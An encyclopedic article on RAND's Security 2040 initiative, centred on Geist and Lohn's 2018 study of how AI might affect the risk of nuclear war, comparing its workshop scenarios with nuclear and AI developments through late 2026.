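# RAND's Security 2040 series and its 2018 study of artificial intelligence and nuclear war

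## What Security 2040 was and the nuclear ideas its AI study used

Security 2040 was an initiative of the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research organisation, to study how technology and social change might alter national and international security by 2040. Between 2018 and 2020 it produced work on artificial intelligence (AI), 3D printing, quantum computing and other subjects. Its best-known product is a short study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* by Geist and Lohn (2018).

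Michael Rich, then RAND's president, launched the Security 2040 initiative, and RAND's Center for Global Risk and Security ran it under its director, Andrew Parasiliti. According to RAND's brochure *Perils and Promise Over the Near Horizon*, the goal was to alert policymakers to risks from emerging technologies and to recommend ways of using them well. RAND paid for the work with gifts from supporters and its own operating income, according to the brochure's web page, *Security 2040* (2018). RAND seems to have chosen the subjects itself, since Geist and Lohn thank Parasiliti and the center for initiating their study.

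Most of the teams read the existing literature, brought experts together and asked them what might go wrong. This method is reasonable for finding dangers nobody has thought through, but less useful for predicting when they will arrive or how large they will be.

### The first three papers

Edward Geist, a historian of Russia, and Andrew Lohn, an electrical engineer, drew on three workshops that RAND held with nuclear specialists and AI researchers in May and June 2017. Their main finding was that AI could upset the nuclear balance by 2040 without becoming superhuman, for instance by helping a state find its enemy's hidden missiles or by giving leaders bad advice in a crisis.

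Johnston, Smith and Irwin (2018), in *Additive Manufacturing in 2040*, studied 3D printing, in which a machine builds an object layer by layer from a digital design. They interviewed eleven industry leaders and researchers between March and August 2017 and held a workshop with 25 experts that May. The two threats that stood out were the spread of weapons and economic dislocation.

3D printing could weaken the controls governments now place on weapons. States regulate guns and drones at the point of sale, and they put pressure on one another through sanctions and export controls. A group with a printer, raw materials and a downloaded design could make a weapon without buying a finished one that a shop or customs officer could stop. Sanctions would also put less pressure on a country that could print the parts it needed. Iran's airline, for example, had long kept an ageing fleet in the air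 with smuggled or improvised parts. Printers that can make most of their own components would also defeat any attempt to restrict the sale of printers. The RAND team was less worried about printed guns themselves. RAND's *Four Ways 3D Printing May Threaten Security* (2018), a summary for general readers, points out that they tend to be flimsy and that a professionally made gun is neither difficult nor expensive to buy.

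The economic argument is that 3D printing a complicated shape costs about as much as printing a simple one, so firms could make more goods close to their buyers. Countries that depend on cheap factory labour would lose work, and trade would shrink. Johnston and colleagues credit trade with helping to make wars between states rarer since 1945.

The paper is better evidence of how 3D printing could do harm than of how much harm it will do. Interviewees' estimates of the share of goods that would come from 3D printers in twenty years ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Many of them worked in the industry, and the team found some through other interviewees' recommendations, a method that tends to select enthusiasts. Johnston and colleagues thought it impossible to prevent all such harm. They favoured controls on rare and dangerous raw materials, and suggested that printers encode a unique mark in everything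 they make so that the police could trace a weapon after an attack.

The third paper, *Speed and Security* by Bouskill, Chonde and Welser (2018), had the broadest subject, which was how security changes when travel, information and decisions all get faster. They reviewed technological, historical and social science literature and held three group discussions across the United States. They hypothesized that the present acceleration could be more intense than earlier ones, would bring new kinds of threat, and would reach different places and social groups unevenly. RAND's brochure gives the example of the computer-chip flaws discovered in 2018, where the pursuit of processing speed had weakened security. It also notes that democracies slow decisions down on purpose so that more people have a say, and that a legislature can easily fall behind the technology it is supposed to govern. The team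 wanted policymakers to set boundaries for the safe use of fast technologies and to share their burdens and benefits fairly. These aims are sensible but too general to check against events.

### The New York workshop and the later reports

A fourth publication, *Discontinuities and Distractions* (Hoehn, Parasiliti and colleagues, 2018), looked at the whole period up to 2040. It reported on a workshop in New York in September 2017, where nineteen people from a wide range of professions studied earlier eras and then tried to anticipate the next 25 years. They sorted developments into "continuities", which surprise nobody even when they come faster than expected, and "discontinuities", which people had thought impossible and never considered, but which change history.

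The main continuities they listed were rising life expectancy in many parts of the world, more frequent extreme weather and continued rapid technological progress. The discontinuities were AI that displaces a significant part of the labour force, advanced gene editing, mass migration caused by climate change, and a shift in the international balance of power due to changes in climate, energy and population. The second list is logically flawed, because the nineteen workshop participants could not name a development that nobody had considered. It was closer to a ranking of known worries, and AI's effect on jobs was already a common one in 2017. The participants also thought that the difficulties of governing liberal democracies were the fundamental obstacle to solving any of these problems.

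The brochure listed eight further projects, including the New York report and a national survey of Americans. The survey's main result, according to RAND's *Millennials Worry Less About National Security Than Baby Boomers Do—for Now* (2018), was that at least 80 percent of baby boomers were very or somewhat worried about North Korea or Islamic extremist groups, compared with roughly 60 to 70 percent of millennials and members of Generation X. The younger groups worried more about money. Marek Posard, the sociologist who co-wrote the survey report, cautioned that the gap might reflect youth rather than generation. A single survey cannot separate the two.

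Three more of the planned projects led to reports in 2020. A study of coastal infrastructure at Hampton Roads, a naval centre in Virginia, became *Building Resilience Together*, on how military bases and local governments can adapt to climate change together. The website Revitalization described it as part of Security 2040. A project on the future battlefield led to *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels, 2020), on devices that pass signals between a brain and a machine. Its closing pages place it in the series. For that report, military and technical experts played a game in July 2018 in which they tried out imagined devices in two scenarios of urban combat. They expected the devices to speed up communication and to let one soldier control several machines at once. They thought direct communication from brain to brain looked both the most transformative and the most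 dangerous. The game tested how useful the devices would be but not whether anyone could build them, because the players had to assume that they worked.

The third of these reports was about quantum computing. The other projects on the list covered citizenship, gender and military service; the effects of economic, demographic and climatic scenarios; and health security.

### One forecast from the series: quantum computers and encryption

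The quantum report can be tested more directly than most of the series because it contains a dated forecast. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, but a large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. For *Securing communications in the quantum computing age*, which carries "Security 2040" above its title, Vermeer and Peet (2020) asked a group of experts when such a machine might exist and whether new encryption would be in place by then.

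The experts' average answer was 2033. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Quantum Computing*, the team used a weighted average because some experts answered "never", which an ordinary average can't include. The experts therefore disagreed more than the single date suggests. RAND's press release, *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications* (2020), put the wait at 12 to 15 years. It expected standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers) within five years, but expected the move to those standards to take decades. That mismatch was the report's main concern. Encrypted messages sent today are also at risk, because an eavesdropper can store them and read them once a capable quantum computer exists.

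It is too early to judge the 2033 forecast, and other estimates differ widely. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, thought a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, was unlikely before 2055 to 2060. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Computing is a Long-Term Cybersecurity Risk, But Deserves Immediate Attention* adds that some experts thought 2035 was possible. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, calls the date uncertain.

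RAND's advice does not depend on the exact date. In its 2020 release, RAND urged an early move to post-quantum cryptography and recommended "cryptographic agility", the ability to replace one encryption method with another quickly. Agility helps against any newly found weakness, whatever its source.

### Deterrence and strategic stability

The study of AI and nuclear war uses terms that Cold War strategists developed. Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from attacking a state or its allies by threatening to strike back. By the later Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each answer an all-out attack by destroying the attacker's society, a situation known as mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Geist and Lohn call MAD a condition rather than a strategy, and say both superpowers hoped to escape it. Ronald Reagan wanted a missile defence, and the Soviet Union built up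 an elaborate civil defence programme. MAD also made American promises to defend Europe harder to believe, because keeping them might lead to the destruction of American cities.

For MAD to hold, each side needs a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that it expects to survive an attack and be able to use in retaliation. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, which threatens the enemy's second-strike force. As missiles became more accurate, fixed underground silos became easier to destroy. The United States, Russia and China put weapons on submarines, and Russia and China also rely on mobile launchers, which are road or rail vehicles that carry a nuclear missile and survive by moving and hiding.

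A state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack can adopt launch under attack, a policy of firing its missiles after it detects an incoming attack but before the attack lands. This lets it retaliate even if its silos are vulnerable. However, its leaders have only minutes to decide, using sensor data, and a false alarm could start a war.

Strategic stability exists when rivals have no significant incentive to provoke one another. Geist and Lohn divide it into three kinds:

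- First-strike stability exists when no state can attack out of the blue without a serious fear of devastating retaliation.
- Crisis stability is about confrontations already under way, like those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, and exists when the two sides can get through one without escalating to war.
- Arms race stability exists when neither side has an inequality in military capabilities that it could exploit.

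A policy that strengthens one kind of stability can weaken another, and automatic retaliation is the clearest example. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union reportedly considered a system, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", that would launch its surviving missiles automatically if it could not reach the political leadership after an American first strike. Such a system helps first-strike stability, since an attacker who killed every Soviet leader would still face retaliation. But it would be dangerous in a crisis. If both sides had put their forces on alert, a communications line to Moscow failed, and a sensor wrongly registered a nuclear explosion, the system's conditions for launching would be met and no one could question the sensor or delay the launch. The Soviet leadership seems to have rejected full automation for a version called Perimetr, which would pass the authority to launch to commanders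 in the field and leave the decision to a person.

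## What the 2017 workshops forecast, and what happened

Geist and Lohn's study drew on three workshops, each with a different group and a different task. Participants considered how nuclear rivalries might develop, how far AI might progress, and what governments could do about the combination.

### The three workshops

RAND held the first workshop at its office in Santa Monica, California, on 1 May 2017. Many of the 16 participants were RAND researchers who worked on nuclear weapons or AI. The organisers assumed that relations between the great powers were easier to predict than the development of AI, so they started with four scenarios in which conflicts between nuclear states got worse:

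- In "resurgent Russia", New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, collapses. Russia gains a significant lead in such weapons by the early 2030s.
- In "rising China", China gradually enlarges its long-range arsenal until it equals those of the United States and Russia.
- In "successful limited use", Pakistan uses short-range nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw, which breaks the taboo on using them.
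- In "regional nuclear war", a collapsing North Korean regime attacks South Korea, Japan and China and devastates the region.

The participants filled in the technical details, such as how many missiles each country would have and how it would watch its enemies and command its forces. They then looked for places where a nuclear state might want AI. They assumed that future weapons would resemble those already in development, because armed forces buy equipment slowly while AI can improve quickly. They seemed to agree that adding advanced AI to these forces would probably make a future standoff less stable, but they suggested that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counterpart.

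The second workshop, in San Francisco on 25 May, had 19 participants. Seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. Participants included prominent AI researchers and nuclear weapons experts from the American national laboratories. Working in smaller groups, they disagreed about whether AI could find an enemy's hidden missiles and whether it should advise leaders in a nuclear crisis. Some wanted to keep decisions in a crisis strictly human, and others called that unrealistic. But most thought nuclear arms control did not offer a model for controlling military AI.

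The third workshop took place at RAND's office in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June. Eight of its 15 participants focused on nuclear issues and five on AI, mostly on policy rather than research. The other two knew how the military buys equipment. Officials came from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department's arms control bureau. The participants had to say how they would deal with the problems from the earlier workshops. They also discussed whether the United States should rethink its plans for new nuclear weapons. They saw many weaknesses in those plans but no obviously better alternative, and noted that institutions at home and abroad discourage any big departure from the "triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers.

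### Four futures for AI and three camps of experts

Geist and Lohn sorted expectations about AI into four possible futures. In an "AI plateau", progress levels off once current techniques mature, perhaps because computer hardware stops improving. In "continuous incremental progress", improvements that look mundane at the time add up to something astonishing over two decades. In a "limited breakout", AI makes a sudden jump, for example by rewriting its own software until it reaches the limits of its hardware, but remains worse than people at some things. In "superintelligence", machines hopelessly outmatch people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a self-improving AI might reach that level in hours or minutes.

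Geist and Lohn thought recent trends arguably made incremental progress the most plausible future, but they admitted that nobody could rigorously justify predicting one future over another.

The 2018 study also sorted the experts into three camps. Complacents doubted that AI could do the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance. They would argue, for instance, that even in 2040 AI could not reliably tell a real missile launcher from a decoy. Alarmists thought AI would make existing forces vulnerable, or at least make states fear that it had. Some participants had worked on earlier attempts to write algorithms for related purposes, and the poor results had left them uneasy about combining AI and nuclear weapons.

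Subversionists stressed that an enemy could trick the AI, and that this might help or harm stability. A state that can fool its enemy's tracking system can trust its second-strike force again, but a state that thinks it can fool its enemy's warning system might be tempted to strike first.

The study's grid combines the camps with the futures. It merges the two middle futures into one column and replaces the plateau with an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest dry up.

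| Camp | AI winter | Incremental progress or limited breakout | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacents | Likely | The data are too thin and the problems too complex, even for advanced AI | Unlikely to exist, but probably safer than people |
| Alarmists | Unlikely | Algorithms that barely work would alarm enemies and could fail in use | Inevitable eventually, and likely to destroy humanity |
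| Subversionists | Neutral | Enemies could make AI fail catastrophically, or the ability to do so could reassure them | Resistant to both subversion and human control |

Geist and Lohn concentrated on the middle column. They reasoned that the nuclear world would change little if AI stalled, and that superintelligence, if it arrived, would either save humanity from nuclear war or destroy humanity, with nuclear weapons only one of many ways to destroy it. The two middle futures also had more support among experts. For nuclear purposes they were nearly the same, because in both the danger would come from mistakes that people and machines would still make.

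A plateau is still worth considering because, as Geist and Lohn themselves pointed out, progress might level off only after large gains, and that would create many of the same problems as the middle futures.

### The overall conclusion and how RAND presented it

Workshop participants agreed that AI had "significant potential to upset the foundations of nuclear stability" and to undermine deterrence by 2040, especially in a world with several nuclear rivalries. They disagreed about how and why this would happen, even within the same profession. They thought the riskiest time would come immediately after AI made something new possible, before anyone understood its limits. Geist and Lohn wrote of the various outcomes that "we cannot predict which—if any—of these scenarios will come to pass".

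They also described how AI could make war less likely. Better intelligence would make it harder to prepare a surprise attack and easier to reassure allies. The United States might then need fewer weapons, which would reassure its enemies. However, this would only work if all sides had equally good intelligence, no aggressive intentions and sound reasons to trust their systems, conditions that Geist and Lohn called fortuitous.

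RAND's press line was that AI "could upend nuclear stability". This fairly summarizes the main worry, and "could" keeps some of the caution. But the line leaves out the disagreement among the experts and the possibility that AI might improve stability.

The workshops' method limits how far readers can rely on the conclusion. The workshops ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so readers cannot judge the participants' expertise or interests. Geist and Lohn thought the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in AI safety than most people in their fields, and that the Complacent view may have been underrepresented as a result. The finding that "participants agreed" AI was dangerous is weaker evidence if people who doubted it were less likely to attend.

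The study also gives no probabilities. A claim that AI has the potential to upset nuclear stability by 2040 would be consistent with almost any outcome, including one in which nothing happened. The workshops' more specific ideas are easier to check.

### The four scenarios by late 2026

RAND used the Santa Monica scenarios to prompt discussion and did not present them as predictions. Comparing them with events is still useful, because the workshop assumed that geopolitics was the more predictable half of the problem.

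The "resurgent Russia" scenario has partly come true. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked, in the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Those six months produced no new agreement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better deal that included China. By August, Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

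But Russia has not gained a significant lead. The two countries' stockpiles stayed relatively stable in 2025, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a press release from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the institute's yearbook, put Russia's stockpile at perhaps 4,400 warheads. Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, was more than eight years behind schedule, and most of its test launches had failed. One test in 2025 badly damaged the launch site.

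The scenario's deadline is the early 2030s, so a Russian lead is still possible. Both countries could put more warheads on the missiles they already have. It will be harder to tell if either does, because the treaty had required them to declare their deployed forces and those declarations have stopped.

China has moved towards parity, but it is still a long way off. SIPRI estimated that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier, and that it was expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated about 600 that July, with more in production. The estimates share authors, so their closeness adds little confidence in either.

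How close China is to parity depends on whether one counts launchers or warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimated that China already had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Many of these are silos in three new fields in the north. The US Defense Department thought China had loaded more than 100 of these silos, while SIPRI reported hundreds in a press release. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has now. To reach roughly 4,000 by 2040, it would have to add about 240 a year, compared with about 20 in 2025. China also keeps most of its warheads in storage, separate from their missiles.

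Neither of the scenarios in which a state uses nuclear weapons has occurred. India and Pakistan fought a brief conflict in May 2025, in which India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both sides took steps to avoid escalation, according to SIPRI. The conflict shows that two nuclear states can fight without using nuclear weapons, but the loss of such bases might provoke a state to use them. North Korea's regime has not collapsed, and its nuclear arsenal has grown to perhaps 60 warheads, with enough material for at least 30 more.

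The scenarios missed some important developments, including a long war in Europe and allies' doubts about American protection. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In March 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in the number of French warheads, and several European countries were interested in nuclear-sharing arrangements with France.

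The workshop's assumption that weapons procurement would be slow has proved more accurate. America's next land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original projected cost. Its predecessor, the Minuteman III, will now stay in service until at least 2050 instead of retiring in the mid-2030s, according to Kristensen and Korda. Much of the American arsenal in 2040 will therefore be equipment that was already old in 2017.

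Geist and Lohn had also expected that nuclear powers that felt insecure might turn to unfamiliar weapons. Their example was Status-6, a nuclear-powered Russian underwater drone that was supposed to use AI to slip past American defences. Russia has continued to develop unusual weapons, and in October 2025 it tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a claimed distance of 14,000 kilometres. The United States is planning a missile defence system called Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion.

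All this fits the study's picture of a less stable nuclear order, but it is weak evidence that AI is the cause. States have older reasons to build up their arsenals, including fear of missile defences and of one another's new missiles. SIPRI notes that American advocates of more warheads cite China's deployments.

Geist and Lohn had argued that all the nuclear powers would need to help build institutions that limit nuclear risk, and there has been one recent move in that direction. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But the joint statement contained no steps towards limits on weapons.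 The leaders also set no timetable, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times.

### The pace of AI and the question of superintelligence

AI has not reached a plateau. Geist and Lohn's examples of AI that ordinary Americans relied on were planning a driving route, scheduling and answering simple e-mails. By late 2026 people were using AI to write software and do mathematical research. In July leading technologists warned that they "could be close to automating AI research". Daryl Kimball quoted the warning in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial for the Arms Control Association, and expected AI systems that improve themselves to arrive soon.

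So far this still fits the study's middle column, because AI has become very capable but remains fallible. Kimball notes that it often sounds confident when it is wrong. Geist and Lohn were therefore right to concentrate on powerful AI that makes mistakes. But they also wrote that AI that improves AI could lead to either a limited breakout or superintelligence. They reported that most AI experts in 2017 did not see superintelligence as imminent or inevitable. It is now harder to leave superintelligence out of a forecast for 2040, which is 14 years away.

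The 2018 study left out superintelligence on the grounds that it would make nuclear questions trivial. This might be true once a superintelligence exists, but it ignores the period before. A government that fears a rival will soon build one and become dominant has a reason to act first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that a race towards superintelligence could invite preventive attack. If the states involved have nuclear weapons, such an attack could lead to nuclear war before anyone has built a superintelligence.

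Geist and Lohn's reasoning supports this objection. One of their main points was that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what rivals believe it can do as on what it actually does. They applied this to systems that track missiles, but it applies equally to superintelligence, since a state could start a war over a machine that its rival was far from building.

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have since taken up the problem in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argued that an all-out race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, would be dangerous for the United States if states expected the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy, which is not meant to win the race or slow it down, borrows from the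 Cold War, when forces that could ride out an attack reduced the pressure to fire first. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering enemies' AI-enabled weapons.

There are good reasons to doubt that a race would end in a preventive attack. The attacker would have to believe that a short lead in AI would become permanent, although rivals might catch up within months. It would also need to know how close the other side was, which is difficult when much of the progress is in software. And an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. The study's Complacents would add that superintelligence is unlikely ever to exist. These doubts make the scenario less likely, but nuclear questions still matter because a government could attack on the basis of a mistaken belief.

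### Arms control for AI and the chip factories

Participants were pessimistic about controlling military AI by treaty. In San Francisco they seemed to agree that governments could not copy the laws and norms that had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, because the two technologies are too different. In Arlington most participants doubted that arms control for AI was feasible or desirable. Many thought it was impossible in practice or would require extreme measures, such as interning AI researchers.

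Workshop participants were more hopeful about using AI to support ordinary arms control, such as by checking whether states were complying with a treaty. One group in Arlington suggested that a future AI system could be the whole control regime, detecting and judging violations without human input. Geist and Lohn called the idea provocative. Rival states would have to let a machine make decisions that they have rarely trusted one another to make.

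Participants also looked for something easier to control than software. One option was the sensors that an AI system would need to find missiles, which governments could monitor more easily than the AI itself. Others were the data, skilled people and computer hardware that AI depends on. Several of the AI researchers thought that the shortage of skilled people was temporary and that better simulations would make training data less important, which might leave hardware as the limiting factor. Only a few factories made components such as graphics processing units, the chips on which much AI runs, so these researchers thought governments might be able to build a control regime around them. Many other participants were sceptical.

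The pessimism about treaties has proved justified so far. In September 2026 the Arms Control Association judged that political, diplomatic and legislative responses to AI's nuclear risks were not keeping up with the technology.

The idea about chips has had a partial test. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls depend on the fact that few factories can produce such chips, as the AI researchers had pointed out. They have made it harder for Chinese companies to buy the best hardware, but companies such as DeepSeek have still built strong models. The United States could impose these controls by itself, whereas the arms control regime discussed in San Francisco would require both countries to accept limits and let each other check compliance.

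## First example: AI that finds mobile nuclear missiles

In the first of their two examples, Geist and Lohn considered a state that uses AI to find its enemy's mobile missile launchers. Russia and China rely heavily on such launchers for their second-strike forces.

### Why a tracker that barely works could be dangerous

A mobile launcher is safe only while the enemy does not know where it is. An attacker that knows only the patrol area would have to bombard that area with nuclear weapons, which is practical only if it can narrow the area down first. Cold War plans for destroying Soviet mobile missiles therefore drew on intelligence about how the Soviet Union usually moved them.

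AI could do much more of this narrowing down. Satellites, drones and radio intercepts each give a partial picture of where a launcher might be, and software could combine them faster than human analysts. As early as the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE) tried to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile missiles. It used expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. B-2 bomber crews would have carried out the plans, so the software would not have controlled any weapons. SAPE was part of a larger set of planned systems that could have seriously threatened the Soviet arsenal, but the AI of the time was not good enough for such work.

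Suppose a state seems to be acquiring a tracker that works. Its rival cannot tell how good the tracker is or be sure that the state will never use it. The rival might build more missiles or adopt a policy of launch under attack. In a crisis, it might strike first for fear of losing its missiles. All of these reactions make war more likely, and the rival could choose any of them even if the tracker did not work.

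Geist and Lohn also suggested that a nearly effective tracker might be more dangerous than one that already worked. One possible reason is that a state expecting its launchers to become vulnerable soon can still use its weapons, and has a motive to do so before the tracker improves.

A state that can track a rival's mobile missiles can also benefit without attacking them, because a rival that fears losing its missiles may back down in a crisis. This helps explain why states want the capability despite the risks. The United States has been interested in tracking the launchers of minor nuclear powers, and Russia and China fear that the same technology could eventually threaten them.

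The weakness of this argument is that it does not establish how much fear it takes to cause a war. According to the study itself, Russian military analysts had argued for years about whether their forces were vulnerable, and Russia had not struck first. The argument is more convincing about arms races and launch policies than about a deliberate first strike.

### How many weapons one launcher takes

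An attacker that finds a launcher may still fail to destroy it, because the launcher can keep moving while the weapon is in the air. To show how much this matters, the study used an unpublished RAND model by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers. The model accounts for limits on sensors and image processing, the speed of each weapon and the distance at which it can destroy a launcher.

A launcher that drives at speed *v* during the attacking weapon's flight time *t* could be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*, which has an area of π(*vt*)². Doubling the flight time therefore quadruples the area the attacker has to cover.

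Suppose, using invented numbers, that a launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour and that one weapon destroys anything within 2.5 kilometres. Five minutes after the attacker last saw it, the launcher is at most 2.5 kilometres from that spot, so one weapon is enough. After ten minutes it could be up to 5 kilometres away. The area to cover is then four times as large, but it takes seven weapons because the circles of destruction must overlap to leave no gaps. After twenty minutes the area is sixteen times as large as it was at five, and the attacker needs more than sixteen weapons. Real launchers can't drive through lakes or dense forest, so the actual areas would be smaller.

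The RAND model's results follow the same pattern:

| Weapon | Number needed to cover one launcher |
|---|---|
| W88 warhead (475 kilotons) on a Trident II missile, ten-minute flight | 3 |
| W76 warhead (100 kilotons) | 5 |
| Accurate nuclear cruise missile fired from close by | 1 or 2 |

If the flight lasted only a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough, and a leader's threat to use them would be much more credible than a threat to use nuclear weapons.

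On these figures, better AI would not be enough to disarm a large nuclear power. At three W88 warheads per launcher, an attacker would need 300 to destroy a force of 100 launchers, even if it knew where every launcher was at the start. But the model counts flight time from the last update of the launcher's position, not from the missile's launch, so a missile that receives a new position in flight is like one fired from closer. AI could help to supply these updates. The missile would still have to steer towards the new position, and Geist and Lohn thought it would need extremely sophisticated guidance to reduce the number of weapons by much.

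Geist and Lohn concluded that a credible attacker would need to base its weapons very close to the launchers. Even then, it would have only minutes to strike and would be under pressure to act at once. The other side would be alarmed to see such forces gathering near its borders and might use its missiles before it lost them. Geist and Lohn therefore suggested a verifiable agreement to keep such weapons a certain distance away.

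This is one of the study's most practical ideas, because inspectors can count missiles at a base much more easily than they can judge an enemy's software. It would be harder to apply to cruise missiles on submarines and aircraft, which can move into range quickly. Outsiders also cannot check how far away the weapons would have to be, because the model is unpublished and the study does not give the launcher speed used to get its results.

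### The dispute over fooling the tracker

At the San Francisco workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could find the launchers. A second group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these systems, one neural network produces fake examples and another tries to tell them from real ones, so the fakes become more and more realistic. The second group argued that most machine learning methods are inherently vulnerable to manipulation, and that states would use this weakness to hide their launchers.

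The AI researchers had good evidence that image recognition systems were easy to fool. However, altering a digital picture is much easier than disguising a missile launcher. The disguise has to work against cameras, radar and radio receivers at the same time, even as the vehicle moves. The hider also cannot test the disguise on the enemy's system. Geist and Lohn noted that it is possible to fool a system without having access to it, but without access it is hard to know whether the trick has worked.

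This weakens the Subversionists' hope that trickery could restore a state's trust in its second-strike force. A disguise can reassure a government only if the government knows the disguise is working. If the government is unsure, it still has the same reasons to build more missiles or loosen its launch rules.

At the third workshop, in Arlington, participants suggested attacking the tracker's sensors and communications instead of its AI. The results would be easier to confirm, but an attack on satellites during a crisis could look like the start of a war. The participants also discussed the AI researchers' argument about fakes but reached no consensus, possibly because most did not know the technical details.

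Chinese military writers have since discussed both approaches. According to Defense One (2025), they have considered physical and cyber attacks on an enemy's data centres, as well as corrupting its data and manipulating its machine learning models. Some urged commanders to move forces in unexpected ways so that enemy systems would misidentify their targets. These writings are about military operations in general and do not show that these methods would work, but they suggest that China would try to confuse an AI tracking its forces.

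### How Russia reacted: Status-6 and the Sarmat

The study opened with Status-6, Russia's underwater drone. In November 2015 Russian television briefly showed a supposedly secret slide about it, which most Western observers thought was a deliberate leak. The slide described a torpedo-shaped vehicle with a range of up to 10,000 kilometres. A submarine would release it in the Arctic, and it would cross the ocean and explode off the American coast, presumably after an American first strike. The drone would need AI because communicating underwater is difficult.

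Geist and Lohn thought that Russia probably saw Status-6 as a last resort for retaliation, but Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon. The example shows how one state's attempt to secure its deterrent can frighten another.

Russia now calls the drone Poseidon, and the project has made slow progress. In late October 2025 President Vladimir Putin claimed that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run for a time. Nilsen (2026) reported in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* that the Khabarovsk, the first of three submarines designed to carry the drone, began sea trials in August 2026. The submarine can reportedly carry six drones and was due to enter service in 2020. In July 2026 the Russian state broadcaster Vesti quoted Putin as saying that work on Poseidon was in its final stage. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported that tests were still under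 way in October and that experts expected the first drones to go on duty before 2030. If they are right, Poseidon will be in service well before the study's target year of 2040. Most of what is known about its performance comes from Russian claims.

Poseidon is weaker evidence for the danger of AI tracking than its place at the start of the study might suggest. Work on the Khabarovsk began in July 2014, and the idea of a giant nuclear torpedo dates from the 1950s. Russia was worried about American missile defences and counterforce weapons in general. AI was part of its response, but there is little sign that AI caused the worry.

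Russia's Sarmat missile fits the argument better. Around 2000, Moscow planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It seems to have changed its mind because it feared that the United States could threaten the mobile missiles, and it invested in the silo-based Sarmat instead. An enemy knows where a silo is, so Russia would probably have to launch the missile before an attack landed. Russia also planned a defence system, Mozyr, to make incoming warheads explode a short distance from the silo. Fear of tracking apparently pushed Russia towards launch under attack, although nobody had shown that the tracking would work.

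The United States has not reacted strongly to the new Russian weapons. A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR 2026) found that they had not changed America's strategic posture. The center considered this a mistake that would make the country appear to be in decline. But the lack of a response also means that Poseidon has not yet set off the kind of arms race the study warned of.

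### Geist's later case for the hider

After 2018 Geist moved closer to the AI researchers' view. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary he co-wrote for the website War on the Rocks, argued that AI might be more useful for deceiving an enemy than for finding one. It described possible "fog of war machines", software that would plan deceptions automatically and send out so many false signals that an enemy's expensive sensors would become useless. Programs that detect fakes need real examples for comparison, and a hider could spoil these by adding signs of fakery to its genuine radio traffic.

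Geist developed the idea in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). In the review *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin (2025) explained Geist's two main reasons for thinking that more sensors would not expose every launcher.

One problem is that the data may be false, because a sensor is faulty or the enemy planted the evidence. An analyst therefore needs a theory about which data to ignore, and more data of the same doubtful quality cannot prove that theory right.

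The other reason is computational complexity, or how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. An attacker needs to identify the launchers before they move. Suppose a radar picks up ten objects, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. With thirty objects there are more than a billion. Good software does not have to check every combination, and extra data can rule many of them out. But each piece of data also has to fit with all the others, and Geist argues that in the worst case the work grows faster than any improvement in computers.

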